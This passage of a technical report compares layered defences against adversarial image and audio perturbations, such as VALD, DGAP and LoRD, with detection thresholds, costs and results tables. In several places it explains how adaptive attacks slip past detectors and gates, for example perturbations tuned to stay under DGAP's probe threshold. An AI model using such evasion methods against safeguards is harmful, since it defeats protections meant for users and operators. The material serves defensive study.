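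πd / (πd + (1−π)α).

For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would only increase the share of correct flags from 1.87% to 1.96%.

A flag should therefore usually trigger cleaning instead of rejection. Rejecting every flagged input would turn away about 53 innocent users for each attacker. With cleaning, those users lose some detail and wait slightly longer, but they still get an answer.

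Cleaning only flagged inputs also greatly reduces the loss of accuracy on clean ones. DiffCAP lowered LLaVA's share of correct answers about text in clean pictures from 37.1% to 28.3%. If the detector sends only 5% of clean pictures to DiffCAP, and accuracy on these falls by the same amount as the average, the overall share falls to about 36.7%. However, the 5% of attacks that the detector misses reach the model uncleaned.

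Rejection can make more sense for a training set than for a stream of user queries. Leaving out an image matters little when there are many others, and perturbed images may be far more common. If 10% of the images are perturbed, about 68% of the images that the same detector flags are actually perturbed. A match with Glaze or NightShade also suggests that the artist objects to training, and leaving the image out respects that wish.

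### Combining two detectors

Two detectors can each catch attacks that the other misses, but an operator who flags an input whenever either detector does also gets the false alarms of both. If each has a false alarm rate of 5% and their errors are independent, a clean input passes both with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the combined false alarm rate is 9.75%. Requiring both detectors to flag an input cuts the rate to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, but an attack then goes undetected if either detector misses it.

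The following table assumes that each detector catches 95% of attacks and that one input in 1,000 is attacked.

| Rule | False alarm rate | Attacks caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Either flags | 9.75% | 99.75% | 1.0% |
| Both must flag | 0.25% | 90.25% | 26.5% |

Requiring both flags nearly doubles the share of missed attacks, from 5% to 9.75%. That may be acceptable if the response is drastic, such as blocking an account. If a flag only triggers cleaning, a missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm, which favours acting on either flag. The operator can then keep the combined false alarm rate at 5% by setting the detectors' thresholds for about 2.5% each.

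Real detectors often violate the independence assumption. Grain or heavy compression may trigger both detectors on the same clean image, and a very small perturbation may escape both. If their false alarms coincided completely, the combined false-alarm rate would be 5% under either rule, and adding the second detector would not reduce it. The operator should therefore run both detectors on the same clean images and measure the combined rate directly.

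### MixDefense, an early combination

In *MixDefense*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2021) combined two detectors, each meant to catch perturbations that the other missed. They treated an input as perturbed if either detector flagged it. They tested the combination on classifiers for handwritten digits, small CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs.

The first detector looks for unusual noise in an image. To suppress most of the picture's content, it subtracts the average of each pixel's red, green and blue values from each of the three, then combines the differences into one number. A filter originally used to find hidden messages in images then amplifies the remaining noise. The filtered values cluster around zero for clean images and spread out for perturbed ones, and the detector measures this spread. Yang, Gao and colleagues chose the threshold using clean images and copies with random noise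 added, so they needed no examples of attacks.

The second detector checks whether the classifier's predicted label matches the input image. A generative model reconstructs the image as if that label were correct, and another network compares the reconstruction with the original. If a perturbation makes the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the reconstruction looks like a speed limit sign and doesn't match the input.

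On test sets with equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, the noise detector was at least 97% accurate for large perturbations but performed poorly on small ones, where the label check was at least 85% accurate. The paper is inconsistent about units, but the boundary between large and small was most likely a change of about 0.07 per pixel value, or 18/255. Mist and PhotoGuard limit their changes to just below that, so the noise detector might miss them, although larger images provide more pixels from which to estimate the noise.

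The combination reduced accuracy on clean images slightly for digits (from 98.6% to 98.2%) and traffic signs (from 97.8% to 96.8%), and more for CIFAR-10 (from 94.3% to 90.3%).

Yang, Gao and their co-authors argue that both detectors resist informed attackers because no gradients can flow through the complete system. But an attacker does not need gradients to evade the noise detector. Changing a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same amount also changes their average by that amount, so the differences between the values and their average stay the same. The noise detector would therefore miss such a grey perturbation at any strength, and only the label check could catch it.

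The label check could in principle work for a captioning model, with the caption in place of the label. But a caption narrows down the picture much less than the name of a traffic sign does, because many different pictures can fit the same caption. The team already expected weaker results on ImageNet, where some pictures fit several labels.

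## Ordering the layers and deciding when each one runs

MixDefense flags perturbed images but leaves the operator to decide what to do with them. Two other classifier defences, both published in 2017, had already combined a detector with a cleaning step, and each showed a problem that also affects defences for generative models.

### MagNet and PixelDefend

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) trained autoencoders to copy normal images. MagNet rejects an image if the copy differs too much from the original. It sends every other image through an autoencoder and gives the copy to the classifier.

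Rejection and cleaning handle perturbations of different sizes. Meng and Chen tested MagNet on a CIFAR-10 classifier with increasingly strong Carlini–Wagner perturbations. Cleaning corrected most of the weak ones and the detector caught most of the strong ones, but neither worked as well at medium strength. Meng and Chen call this a window of opportunity for the attacker, although MagNet still rejected or correctly classified more than 80% of the medium-strength images. An operator who tests a combined defence at only one perturbation budget could miss such a gap.

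*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) uses a single generative model to detect perturbed images and to clean them. It treats an image as suspicious if the model assigns it a low probability. To clean the image, it changes each pixel to the most probable value within a fixed range, which was 16 levels in either direction for CIFAR-10.

Cleaning removed most of the signal the detector relied on. For two attacks that search for very small changes, the cleaned images were barely distinguishable from normal ones. A detector placed after the denoiser would therefore find little to flag, even if the cleaned image still misled the model. The detector should receive the original input, even in systems that denoise everything.

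Song and colleagues also built an adaptive version that leaves an image unchanged if its probability is high. On CIFAR-10, with a classifier trained on perturbed examples, this raised accuracy on clean images from 88% to 90%. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy under the strongest attack they tried was 70%, compared with 69% without this check. However, they set the threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks, which a real operator would not have.

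Attacks aimed at the complete systems later defeated both defences. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reported such an attack on MagNet only six months after MagNet appeared.

### Three ways to connect the layers

An operator can run every layer on every input, run a detector first and clean only the inputs it flags, or clean every input lightly and use the resulting change to decide which inputs need stronger cleaning.

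Running every layer on every input gives the attacker no gate to evade. But every clean input loses some detail, so the operator has to keep the cleaning gentle, even if perturbed inputs need more. The layers also affect one another. If a denoiser has already smoothed the picture, UDAP will match the latent to the smoothed version. Smooth pictures are probably easier to reconstruct, so UDAP's stopping rule may end the correction sooner. An operator who puts a denoiser in front of UDAP should therefore reset the stopping threshold using denoised clean pictures.

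Adding another cleaning layer does not always help. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) reports tests on a classification task, checking a speaker's identity. The tests measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Under attacks that took the defence into account, this rate was 11.2% with the purifier PnP-Diff alone. Combining PnP-Diff with the purifier AudioPure raised it to 12.0%, and combining it with another purifier, DiffWavePnP, raised it to 20.6%.

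Running the detector first lets most clean inputs skip denoising. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) applied this arrangement to classifiers in *DDAD*. Their detector measures how much the distribution of a batch of 100 images differs from that of a batch of clean reference images. If the difference is small, the batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise, a denoiser cleans the whole batch first. On CIFAR-10, DDAD reached 94.2% accuracy on clean images and 67.5% when an attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 targeted the entire defence. DiffPure, which cleans every input, reached 90.1% and 46.8%.

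The 67.5% figure applies to batches in which every image is perturbed. When only some images were perturbed, the detector often passed the whole batch uncleaned, and overall accuracy fell from over 90% to about 80%. A single perturbed image among 99 harmless ones would probably get through. Batching also forces a service to wait until enough requests have arrived. The method is better suited to training sets, where the operator already has all the images, though the detector can also miss perturbed images mixed with clean ones there.

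Zhang, Rubinstein and their co-authors argue that evading their detector also weakens the attack. For a task with two classes, they prove that

error on perturbed images ≤ error on clean images + d,

where d is the distance between the distributions of clean and perturbed images. An attacker who reduces d to avoid detection therefore also lowers the limit on the errors. But d can be as high as 2, while an error rate cannot exceed 1, so the limit is meaningless once d reaches 1. Even invisible perturbations can make d that large if they contain patterns that almost never occur in clean images. The detector also estimates a different distance from the one in the proof. A perturbed image that passes the detector can therefore still do full damage.

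If light cleaning runs first, the cleaner can also serve as a detector. MagNet already used a version of this, comparing the classifier's outputs before and after the autoencoder. The speaker-verification study flagged recordings whose score changed strongly after purification, with thresholds set using only clean recordings. This worked well with most of the purifiers tested.

Light cleaning also changes some harmless inputs, which is the weakness of this arrangement. In one test by Kim and colleagues, the change in a deepfake classifier's output after median filtering separated perturbed fakes from unperturbed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. When they compared the perturbed fakes with real photographs compressed at JPEG quality 80, the AUROC was 0.530, little better than guessing.

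### What a missed detection costs

A gate allows stronger cleaning because most clean inputs skip that step, but any perturbed input that the detector misses reaches the model uncleaned. The earlier results give an estimate of how much this matters, since without cleaning LLaVA answered no questions about text in pictures correctly at a budget of 4/255.

The table gives the expected share of correct answers if a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean pictures. It compares a detector that catches 95% of perturbed pictures with one that catches only a third, as can happen when the attacker knows about it.

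| Arrangement | Clean pictures | Perturbed, 95% caught | Perturbed, a third caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffCAP on every picture | 28.3% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| DiffCAP on flagged pictures only | 36.7% | 27.5% | 9.6% |
| DiffCAP on flagged pictures, JPEG on the rest | 34.3% | 28.5% | 23.7% |

If the detector catches 95% of attacks, cleaning only flagged pictures gives more correct answers overall than cleaning every picture, unless more than about 85% of all pictures are perturbed. If it catches a third, the break-even point falls to about 30%. Most services receive far fewer attacks than that, so cleaning only flagged pictures is better on average in both cases. But the average is the wrong measure if a single successful attack can do serious harm, for example when the model's answer decides whether a payment goes through.

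Compressing the pictures that pass the gate limits the damage from missed attacks but loses 2.4 percentage points on clean pictures. The estimate assumes that JPEG works as well on the missed perturbations as on the average one, and that the attacker has not prepared for compression. The detector must also run on each picture before compression.

### VALD: two checks before the expensive step

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) is a gated, training-free defence for vision-language models. It makes ten altered copies of each picture by cropping off a narrow margin, masking some pixels, blurring, or compressing as JPEG. A clean picture should keep its meaning under these changes, while a perturbation may lose its effect.

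VALD's early check works on the vision encoder's embeddings. If z(x) is the embedding of the picture and z(Tₖ(x)) that of its k-th copy, VALD treats the picture as clean when

(1/10)·Σₖ sim(z(x), z(Tₖ(x))) ≥ τ,

where sim measures similarity. Kadvil and colleagues set τ so that 5% of clean pictures fail the check. A picture that passes gets the model's ordinary answer.

If a picture fails the earlier check, the vision-language model describes the original and all ten copies. A late check then turns the descriptions into vectors and computes how similar each one is to the others. If two descriptions differ too much in their pattern of similarities, the picture remains flagged. Otherwise, VALD returns the description of the original. The late check clears a further 0.5% to 1% of clean pictures.

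For the remaining pictures, the language model Gemma-3-27B merges the eleven descriptions without seeing the picture. Its instructions are to keep what most descriptions share and to distrust details that appear only in the description of the original. In one example, the perturbed original was described as a coconut beauty product and its copies as a bench in a snowy park, and the merged text described the park.

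Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD on LLaVA, a generative model, using 1,000 COCO photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They compared its captions with human-written ones by the similarity of their sentence embeddings.

| Photographs | Similarity, undefended | Similarity with VALD | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.722 | 0.723 | 4.0% |
| MF-ii attack | 0.268 | 0.716 | 99.8% |
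| MixAttack | 0.440 | 0.701 | 99.1% |
| M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.673 | 99.5% |

MF-ii and MixAttack use the vision encoder's weights. M-Attack is a black-box attack that crops the image during its search so that the perturbation survives cropping. VALD restores captions almost to the clean level against MF-ii but leaves a larger gap against M-Attack.

Detection was less reliable on the newer model Qwen3-VL, where VALD flagged 91.2% of MixAttack pictures and 7% of clean ones. Most of the attacks it missed seem to have failed anyway, because the similarity scores under attack rose by at most 0.002 when Kadvil and colleagues switched off both checks and merged descriptions for every picture.

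Without the checks, captions for clean photographs improved slightly, from 0.723 to 0.733 for LLaVA and from 0.705 to 0.726 for MiniGPT-v2. The checks therefore save time here but do not protect quality. Unlike merging several descriptions, diffusion-based cleaning often removes detail that the model needs.

### Why VALD mixes its transformations

Kadvil and colleagues also tested each kind of transformation separately. With crops alone, the similarity score under M-Attack was 0.359, no better than the 0.360 with no defence. The attack was built to survive crops, so all ten cropped copies led to the same error. Masking alone reached 0.687, JPEG compression 0.701 and blurring 0.707.

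The mixture scored 0.673, worse than three of the four transformations it combines. Blurring alone also beat it on MF-ii and MixAttack. The mixture is still the safer choice against an unknown attacker, because a perturbation designed to survive blurring might make a defence based only on blurring fail as badly as cropping did here. For the same reason, the scores for single transformations are weak evidence of how each would perform once attackers expect it.

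Using more copies helped only up to a point. Under M-Attack, the score rose from 0.398 with two copies to 0.673 with ten, but fell to 0.640 with twelve. Merging can discard an error that appears in a few descriptions, but not one that most of them share. In one case, most descriptions of a noisy picture of two motorcycles mentioned three, so the merged description did too.

SmoothVLM, an earlier defence, also queries the model with several copies, but picks an answer at random from the largest group of similar answers. VALD did better in most tests, but under M-Attack at a budget of 24/255, SmoothVLM scored 0.648 and VALD 0.623. Kadvil and colleagues did not test an attack on the whole of VALD, such as one that passes the early check by keeping the embeddings stable across all four transformations.

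### What the gate saves

A photograph that passes VALD's early check takes 1.9 seconds on one workstation graphics card, only 0.1 seconds more than without a defence. A photograph that goes through every stage takes 22.9 seconds, of which 18 go to describing the original and its copies. If f is the share of photographs that fail the early check, the average time per photograph is about

1.9 + 21.0·f seconds.

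With no attacks and a false alarm rate of 5%, f is 0.05 and the average is 2.95 seconds. If 10% of the photographs are attacked and the check catches them all, f is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145 and the average rises to about 4.9 seconds. The formula slightly overestimates the time, since photographs cleared by the late check skip the final merging. When 5% of the photographs are attacked, it gives 3.9 seconds, and Kadvil and colleagues measured 3.8 seconds. When 50% are attacked, it gives 12.9 seconds, and they measured 12.8 to 12.9 seconds.

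False alarms on unfamiliar clean photographs can add more processing time than attacks. When Kadvil and colleagues applied thresholds set on COCO to another collection, Flickr8k, VALD flagged more of the clean photographs. If a service's false alarm rate rose to 30%, the average processing time would be 8.2 seconds per image even with no attacks. An attacker can also use the gate to slow the service down by sending perturbed images, each of which occupies the hardware for twelve times as long as a clean one.

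### DGAP: probe, gate, purify

In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) tested DGAP, an arrangement that starts with light cleaning. It protects a classifier that judges whether speech is genuine or fake. The attacker perturbs a fake recording so that it passes as genuine.

DGAP cleans sound as if it were a picture. It converts the recording into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment, and applies a diffusion model in the same way as DiffPure. It then works in three steps:

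1. Probe: DGAP cleans a copy of the recording v with a little noise and measures how far the classifier's score for "genuine" falls: d(v) = s(v) − s(v̂), where v̂ is the cleaned copy.
2. Gate: it compares d(v) with a threshold η = μ + γσ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of d for unperturbed recordings, and γ controls how strict the gate is.
3. Purify: if d(v) is above η, DGAP cleans the original recording with much more noise and classifies the result. Otherwise, it classifies the original unchanged.

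The probe and the purification use separate noise levels because the probe should barely affect unperturbed recordings, while the purification must remove the attack. For the AASIST classifier, Kayhan and Yan chose level 280 of 1,000 for the purification. When they purified every recording, the best level was only 160.

Each value in the next table is the equal error rate on unperturbed recordings plus the average equal error rate under three attacks designed without accounting for the defence. Lower values are better.

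| Defence | AASIST | RawGAT-ST | Res-TSSDNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 24.0 | 50.9 |
| Same cleaning for every recording | 12.6 | 11.3 | 29.7 |
| DGAP | 5.6 | 5.2 | 21.7 |

Computing the gate's μ and σ requires no attacked recordings, but Kayhan and Yan used attacked recordings to choose γ and both noise levels. Those recordings came from the same three kinds of attack as the test recordings, so DGAP may do worse against other kinds.

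To test the gate, Kayhan and Yan applied DGAP's strong cleaning to every recording. The error rate under attack was higher than with the gate in all nine combinations of classifier and attack. For AASIST under a PGD attack, the error rate was 24.4% with strong cleaning, 20.8% with the best uniform level and 9.3% with the gate. Strong cleaning also raised AASIST's error rate on unperturbed recordings to 6.3%, compared with 2.3% with the gate.

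Part of the gain comes from how Kayhan and Yan measured the errors. The error rates under attack cover both perturbed fakes and unperturbed genuine recordings, so a gate lowers them by leaving the genuine ones unchanged. This benefits users, but it does not mean that the gate helps remove perturbations. Kayhan and Yan also made the comparison on the same recordings they had used to choose the settings.

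### When the attacker knows about DGAP's gate

Kayhan and Yan then let the attacker optimise the perturbation against the complete system, including the gate. The table again adds the error rates on unperturbed and attacked recordings. Quantisation rounds the waveform to coarser values, and a band-pass filter removes very low and very high frequencies.

| Defence | AASIST | RawGAT-ST |
|---|---|---|
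| None | 64.2 | 24.2 |
| Quantisation | 20.0 | 20.8 |
| Band-pass filter | 25.0 | 15.8 |
| Same diffusion cleaning for every recording | 29.2 | 18.3 |
| DGAP | 25.0 | 14.2 |

On AASIST, DGAP did worse than simple quantisation and tied with the band-pass filter. DGAP came first on RawGAT-ST, but there were only 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings, so its lead over the band-pass filter amounts to about one recording in each of the two error rates.

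DGAP became weaker mainly because the perturbations evaded the gate, which flagged only 33.3% of the attacked recordings for AASIST and 34.2% for RawGAT-ST, down from 93.0% and 94.4% when the attacker ignored the defence. Many attacked recordings had score changes just below the threshold. The perturbations still did less damage than without a defence because they had to both fool the classifier and survive the probe.

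A stronger attack might do more than this one, which used 20 optimisation steps with eight random runs each and, when computing gradients, treated DGAP's cleaning as if it left the recording unchanged. The attack aimed only for a high final score and did not explicitly keep the score change small. Kayhan and Yan suggest choosing the probe's noise level at random or probing at several levels, which would make the threshold harder to target.

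DGAP's probe is also slow. For AASIST it takes 6 seconds per recording, and the strong cleaning adds another 42 seconds for each recording it flags. Unperturbed recordings take 8.2 seconds on average, and attacked ones 45.5. Cleaning every recording at level 160 would take about 24 seconds each, so DGAP saves time as long as it flags fewer than about 43% of recordings. On Res-TSSDNet, DGAP wrongly flagged 23.9% of unperturbed recordings, which raised the average time for all unperturbed recordings to 14.9 seconds.

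### LoRD: a gradual gate inside the generator

VALD and DGAP either clean an input strongly or leave it alone. LoRD makes this decision gradual and builds detection and defence into the image generator itself (Zhu and Huang, 2026, *A Low-Rank Defense Method for Adversarial Attack on Diffusion Models*). It protects the fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion on a few pictures.

It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. LoRA keeps a large weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices A and B, whose product is added to W. LoRD adds another matrix B′ for perturbed inputs. Apart from a constant scaling factor, a layer's output for the features x is

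h = Wx + BAx + λ·B′Ax.

A small network computes λ, a number between 0 and 1, from BAx. Ideally, λ is close to 0 for a clean input, which switches the extra branch off, and close to 1 for a perturbed one. A borderline input receives part of the correction, so a small error in λ does not leave it undefended.

Zhu and Huang train LoRD on 1,000 pictures and perturbed copies of them, with the loss

L = L_clean + 2·L_perturbed + 0.1·L_detect.

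The first two terms are the generator's ordinary training loss on clean and perturbed pictures, and L_detect penalises wrong values of λ. The trained LoRD then stays in the model while an ordinary LoRA learns the new subject from pictures that may be perturbed.

LoRD was tested against ACE, an attack from the second version of Mist that targets LoRA fine-tuning. The comparison method trains a single low-rank branch on clean and perturbed pictures, without λ. The table gives the FID between generated pictures and clean originals, so lower values are better.

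| Pictures | Budget | No defence | Single branch | LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ portraits | 8/255 | 154.2 | 146.7 | 100.7 |
| VGGFace2 portraits | 4/255 | 182.8 | 152.5 | 137.9 |
| Landscapes | 16/255 | 133.3 | 150.1 | 95.3 |

Treating clean and perturbed inputs separately therefore seems to help a generative model too. LoRD's results also stayed stable when Zhu and Huang varied the share of perturbed portraits in the training set, while ordinary LoRA got steadily worse. They report no FID for training on clean pictures alone, so it is unclear how much damage remains.

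Zhu and Huang also report no detection rate, so it is unclear how well λ works as a detector. The extra branch could be improving all pictures regardless of λ. Fixing λ at 1 for every input would test this. They did not try an attacker who knows about LoRD, and such an attacker could aim for a low λ just as DGAP's attacker aimed for a small score change. LoRD also requires access to the generator's weights, so users of a closed service cannot apply it.

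### Choosing an arrangement

An operator can choose between these arrangements with a few measurements on their own inputs:

1. Measure what the strongest useful cleaning does to clean inputs. If the loss is negligible and the delay acceptable, run it on everything. This suits someone preparing a few portraits for training, since UDAP barely lowered the likeness on clean ones.
2. If cleaning does noticeable harm or takes too long, look for a signal to control it. Try the change after light cleaning if the cleaner has a fast, gentle setting, and include compressed and grainy inputs in the test. If these change as much as perturbed ones, use a separate detector that does not react to compression.
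3. Calculate the average time as g + f·h, where g is the time for the gate, h the time for the strong cleaning and f the share of inputs flagged. A gate saves time compared with strong cleaning for everything only if f is below 1 − g/h. Repeat the calculation for a flood of attacks and for a sudden rise in false alarms.
4. Give the detector the original input and set its threshold on clean inputs in that same form. Reset the thresholds of later layers whenever an earlier layer changes.
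5. Decide what happens to inputs that pass. If a missed attack would be serious, apply a light filter to them and reserve the strong cleaning for flagged inputs. If even a few missed attacks are unacceptable, give up the gate and accept the loss on clean inputs.
6. Compare the finished arrangement with the best single layer, such as JPEG compression or quantisation, on clean inputs and under an attack that includes the gate. If the single layer does as well, use that, because it is faster and has fewer thresholds to maintain.

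## Checking whether the layers stop different perturbations

A second layer is worth its delay and lost detail only if it stops attacks that the first one misses. Suppose two layers each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 4% of attacks (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 20% get past both, and the second layer adds nothing. VALD's ten cropped copies came close to the second case under an attack designed to survive cropping.

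Attackers also choose which kind of perturbation to use. Suppose both layers stop every perturbation aimed at the encoder but miss 40% of those aimed at the noise-removing network. If attacks are split evenly between the two kinds, each layer misses 20% on average. But an attacker who discovers this weakness will use only the second kind, and 16% of those attacks will get past both layers even if the misses are independent. If instead each layer missed perturbations of only one kind, and the kind was different for each layer, nothing would get past both. The operator should judge a combination of layers by its results on the worst kind of perturbation, because the average can be low even when many attacks of one kind succeed.

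Published results usually give only each layer's average, but even that limits the possible overlap. If two layers miss shares a and b of the same inputs, the share that both miss lies between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

If two layers each miss 20% of the same set of perturbations, the share that both miss can be anything from 0 to 20%. If they each miss 80%, that share is at least 60%.

### Building a table of layers and perturbations

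An operator can measure joint misses directly:

1. Choose perturbations that exploit different weaknesses, and include unperturbed inputs.
2. Run each layer on its own on the same inputs. For every input, record whether the final caption, edit or portrait is acceptable.
3. For each kind of perturbation, count the inputs on which both layers fail.
4. Run the layers together in their final order and count the failures again, because the second layer receives the first one's output.

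The following made-up example has 100 inputs per row.

| Perturbation aimed at | Denoiser fails | Purifier fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| Noise-removing network | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Noise-removing network, hardened against image processing | 40 | 20 | 18 |

Each layer fails on 20% of all inputs, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 4%. In the first two rows, the number of joint failures matches the product of the separate rates. In the third, that product would give 8 joint failures, but both layers fail on 18 inputs, nearly all of those that defeat the purifier. An attacker would choose the perturbation in this row. With only 100 inputs, the true joint failure rate for this row could plausibly be from 12% to 27%, so comparing two similar combinations of layers would require many more inputs.

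The fourth step matters because each cleaning layer may remove only part of a perturbation, and removing that part may make no difference by itself. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on an ImageNet classifier in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*. They had both the clean and the perturbed version of each image, so they could remove part of the perturbation without altering the underlying image. They split the perturbation into one band of coarse structure and three bands of fine detail. At a budget of 8/255, removing the coarse band alone raised accuracy under a PGD attack to only 2%, and removing any one of the fine bands left it at 0%. Removing the coarse band and two of the fine ones raised it to 70%, compared with 79% on clean images.

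If three layers each removed one of these bands, each would look useless when tested alone, and an operator relying on those separate results would reject a combination that works. Real cleaners also damage the picture, so they would gain less than in this idealised test.

The same experiments show that how much of a perturbation a layer removes is a poor guide to how much accuracy it restores. When Niu and colleagues deleted a random 80% of a simpler, one-step perturbation from the pixels, accuracy rose only from 11% to 17%. In another test, they passed images through an autoencoder and removed 75% of the disturbance that a PGD perturbation caused in its latent, and accuracy reached about 48%.

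### Nine purifiers against seven perturbations

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) published the most useful table for image generators in *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models*. They protected portraits of four people with seven perturbations, cleaned them with nine existing purifiers and one of their own, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the cleaned portraits with DreamBooth. The default perturbation budget was 11/255.

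Each entry gives identity similarity, a weighted average of scores from two face-recognition networks, followed by image quality, the average of two automatic ratings. Both run from −1 to 1, and higher is better for whoever trains the model. ASPL is the alternating version of Anti-DreamBooth. Latent DiffPure adds and removes the noise in Stable Diffusion's latent space, and DDSPure searches for a suitable noise level. The table leaves out two other versions of Anti-DreamBooth and a second version of latent DiffPure.

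| Cleaning | Unperturbed | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak | Glaze | ASPL | AdvDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.13 / 0.15 | −0.18 / −0.24 | −0.35 / −0.53 | −0.28 / −0.28 | −0.67 / −0.52 | −0.27 / −0.36 |
| Gaussian blur | −0.23 / −0.52 | −0.23 / −0.53 | −0.07 / −0.63 | −0.18 / −0.54 | −0.20 / −0.57 | −0.11 / −0.57 |
| JPEG | −0.27 / −0.13 | −0.13 / 0.07 | −0.34 / −0.38 | −0.19 / −0.03 | −0.21 / −0.52 | −0.15 / −0.02 |
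| Total-variation smoothing | −0.15 / −0.64 | −0.15 / −0.64 | −0.11 / −0.69 | −0.11 / −0.66 | −0.16 / −0.66 | −0.12 / −0.65 |
| DiffPure | −0.34 / −0.60 | −0.25 / −0.55 | −0.28 / −0.58 | −0.41 / −0.59 | −0.43 / −0.54 | −0.40 / −0.55 |
| Latent DiffPure | −0.28 / 0.21 | −0.25 / −0.47 | −0.31 / −0.51 | −0.41 / −0.47 | −0.31 / −0.61 | −0.57 / −0.30 |
| DDSPure | −0.25 / −0.38 | −0.12 / −0.37 | −0.16 / −0.49 | −0.22 / −0.41 | −0.05 / −0.38 | −0.19 / −0.43 |
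| GrIDPure | −0.46 / −0.17 | −0.03 / −0.22 | −0.23 / −0.25 | −0.24 / −0.13 | −0.21 / −0.16 | −0.09 / −0.18 |
| IMPRESS | −0.02 / −0.18 | −0.16 / −0.21 | −0.34 / −0.29 | −0.10 / −0.43 | −0.16 / −0.49 | −0.34 / −0.34 |
| Liu and colleagues' stack | 0.14 / 0.54 | 0.24 / 0.63 | 0.38 / 0.58 | 0.31 / 0.66 | 0.09 / 0.62 | 0.29 / 0.67 |

The best purifier depends on the perturbation. JPEG compression brings identity similarity and image quality under PhotoGuard close to their values for unperturbed photographs. Under MetaCloak, it barely changes identity similarity, from −0.35 to −0.34. Blurring raises it to −0.07, but the generated pictures then have a quality score of only −0.63.

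Comparing each entry with the first column of the same row, which covers unperturbed photographs, separates damage done by the defence from perturbation that survives it. Blurring gives a quality of −0.52 even for unperturbed photographs, so most of the loss comes from the blur. With GrIDPure, quality is −0.17 for unperturbed photographs and between −0.13 and −0.25 for all seven perturbations, so it removes nearly all of their effect on quality but does some damage of its own. With JPEG, quality falls from −0.13 for unperturbed photographs to −0.52 under ASPL, so much of that perturbation survives.

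GrIDPure and JPEG have similar mean quality over all seven perturbations (−0.20 and −0.26), but their worst results are −0.25 and −0.52. An operator who could pick the better of the two for each perturbation would raise the mean to −0.12, but the worst result would stay at −0.25. That result occurs under MetaCloak, where none of the other existing purifiers scores above −0.25. MetaCloak was also the hardest perturbation for UDAP in tests by Zheng's group, as measured by face detection failure rate.

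The identity scores are much less reliable. Training on unperturbed photographs gives −0.13, which would normally mean that the generated faces do not resemble the person. Several cleaned sets score higher. GrIDPure's identity score is lower for unperturbed photographs than for any perturbed ones. The test included only four people, so differences of 0.2 or 0.3 may be due to chance, including the apparent success of blurring against MetaCloak.

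Rankings also change between studies. DiffPure does badly here even on unperturbed photographs, but it ranked best overall in the DreamBooth tests by Chen and colleagues. They found that it still undid the protection when they used 20 or 100 steps instead of 50. The two groups used different quality measures and perturbation budgets, and perhaps different DiffPure settings. An operator can use such tables to choose candidates, but has to test the final combination on their own system.

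### Taking a three-part stack apart

The stack in the last row of the table has two cleaning modules and a change to the training. The first module, CodeFormer, restores faces. It encodes a face and replaces the features with entries from a codebook, a fixed set of features learned from faces. A slightly perturbed face should often get the same entries as the clean one, much as rounding in JPEG removes small changes. The second module shrinks the picture to 128×128 pixels, which discards fine detail, and uses a diffusion model to enlarge it to 512×512. Although CodeFormer uses a latent of its own, this report counts both modules as input denoising because they return an ordinary picture before Stable Diffusion encodes it.

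The third part, contrastive decoupling learning (CDL), is meant to keep the remaining perturbation separate from the person. DreamBooth normally links a made-up word such as "sks" to whatever the photographs have in common, which may include the perturbation. With CDL, the prompt for each of these photographs ends in "with t@j noisy pattern", while the prompt for pictures of other people ends in "without t@j noisy pattern". The model can then link the perturbation to the new phrase instead of to "sks". When generating a picture, the user asks for one "without" the pattern.

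CDL also steers generation away from the words "noisy, abstract, pattern, low quality". At each step, it combines two noise predictions,

ε̃ = (1 + w)·ε(z, prompt) − w·ε(z, unwanted words),

with w = 7.5. This can improve any picture, whether or not a perturbation was present. With the complete stack, quality for unperturbed photographs rose from 0.15 to 0.54, so the fair target for perturbed ones is 0.54. The scores above the level of clean training therefore do not show that the stack removes perturbations perfectly.

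Liu and colleagues removed the modules one at a time and in pairs. The last column averages identity similarity and quality.

| CodeFormer | Enlargement | CDL | Identity | Quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.256 | 0.514 | 0.385 |
| Yes | Yes | No | −0.215 | 0.028 | −0.094 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.339 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.190 | 0.260 | 0.225 |
| Yes | No | No | −0.336 | 0.020 | −0.158 |
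| No | Yes | No | −0.059 | −0.439 | −0.249 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.160 | 0.038 | 0.099 |
| No | No | No | −0.271 | −0.425 | −0.348 |

The modules' separate gains add up to almost exactly their combined gain. CodeFormer alone improves the average by 0.190, enlargement by 0.099 and CDL by 0.447, a total of 0.736. All three together improve it by 0.733. If the modules corrected the same damage, the combined gain would be clearly smaller. But these figures are averages over pictures, so they cannot show whether the modules fail on the same pictures.

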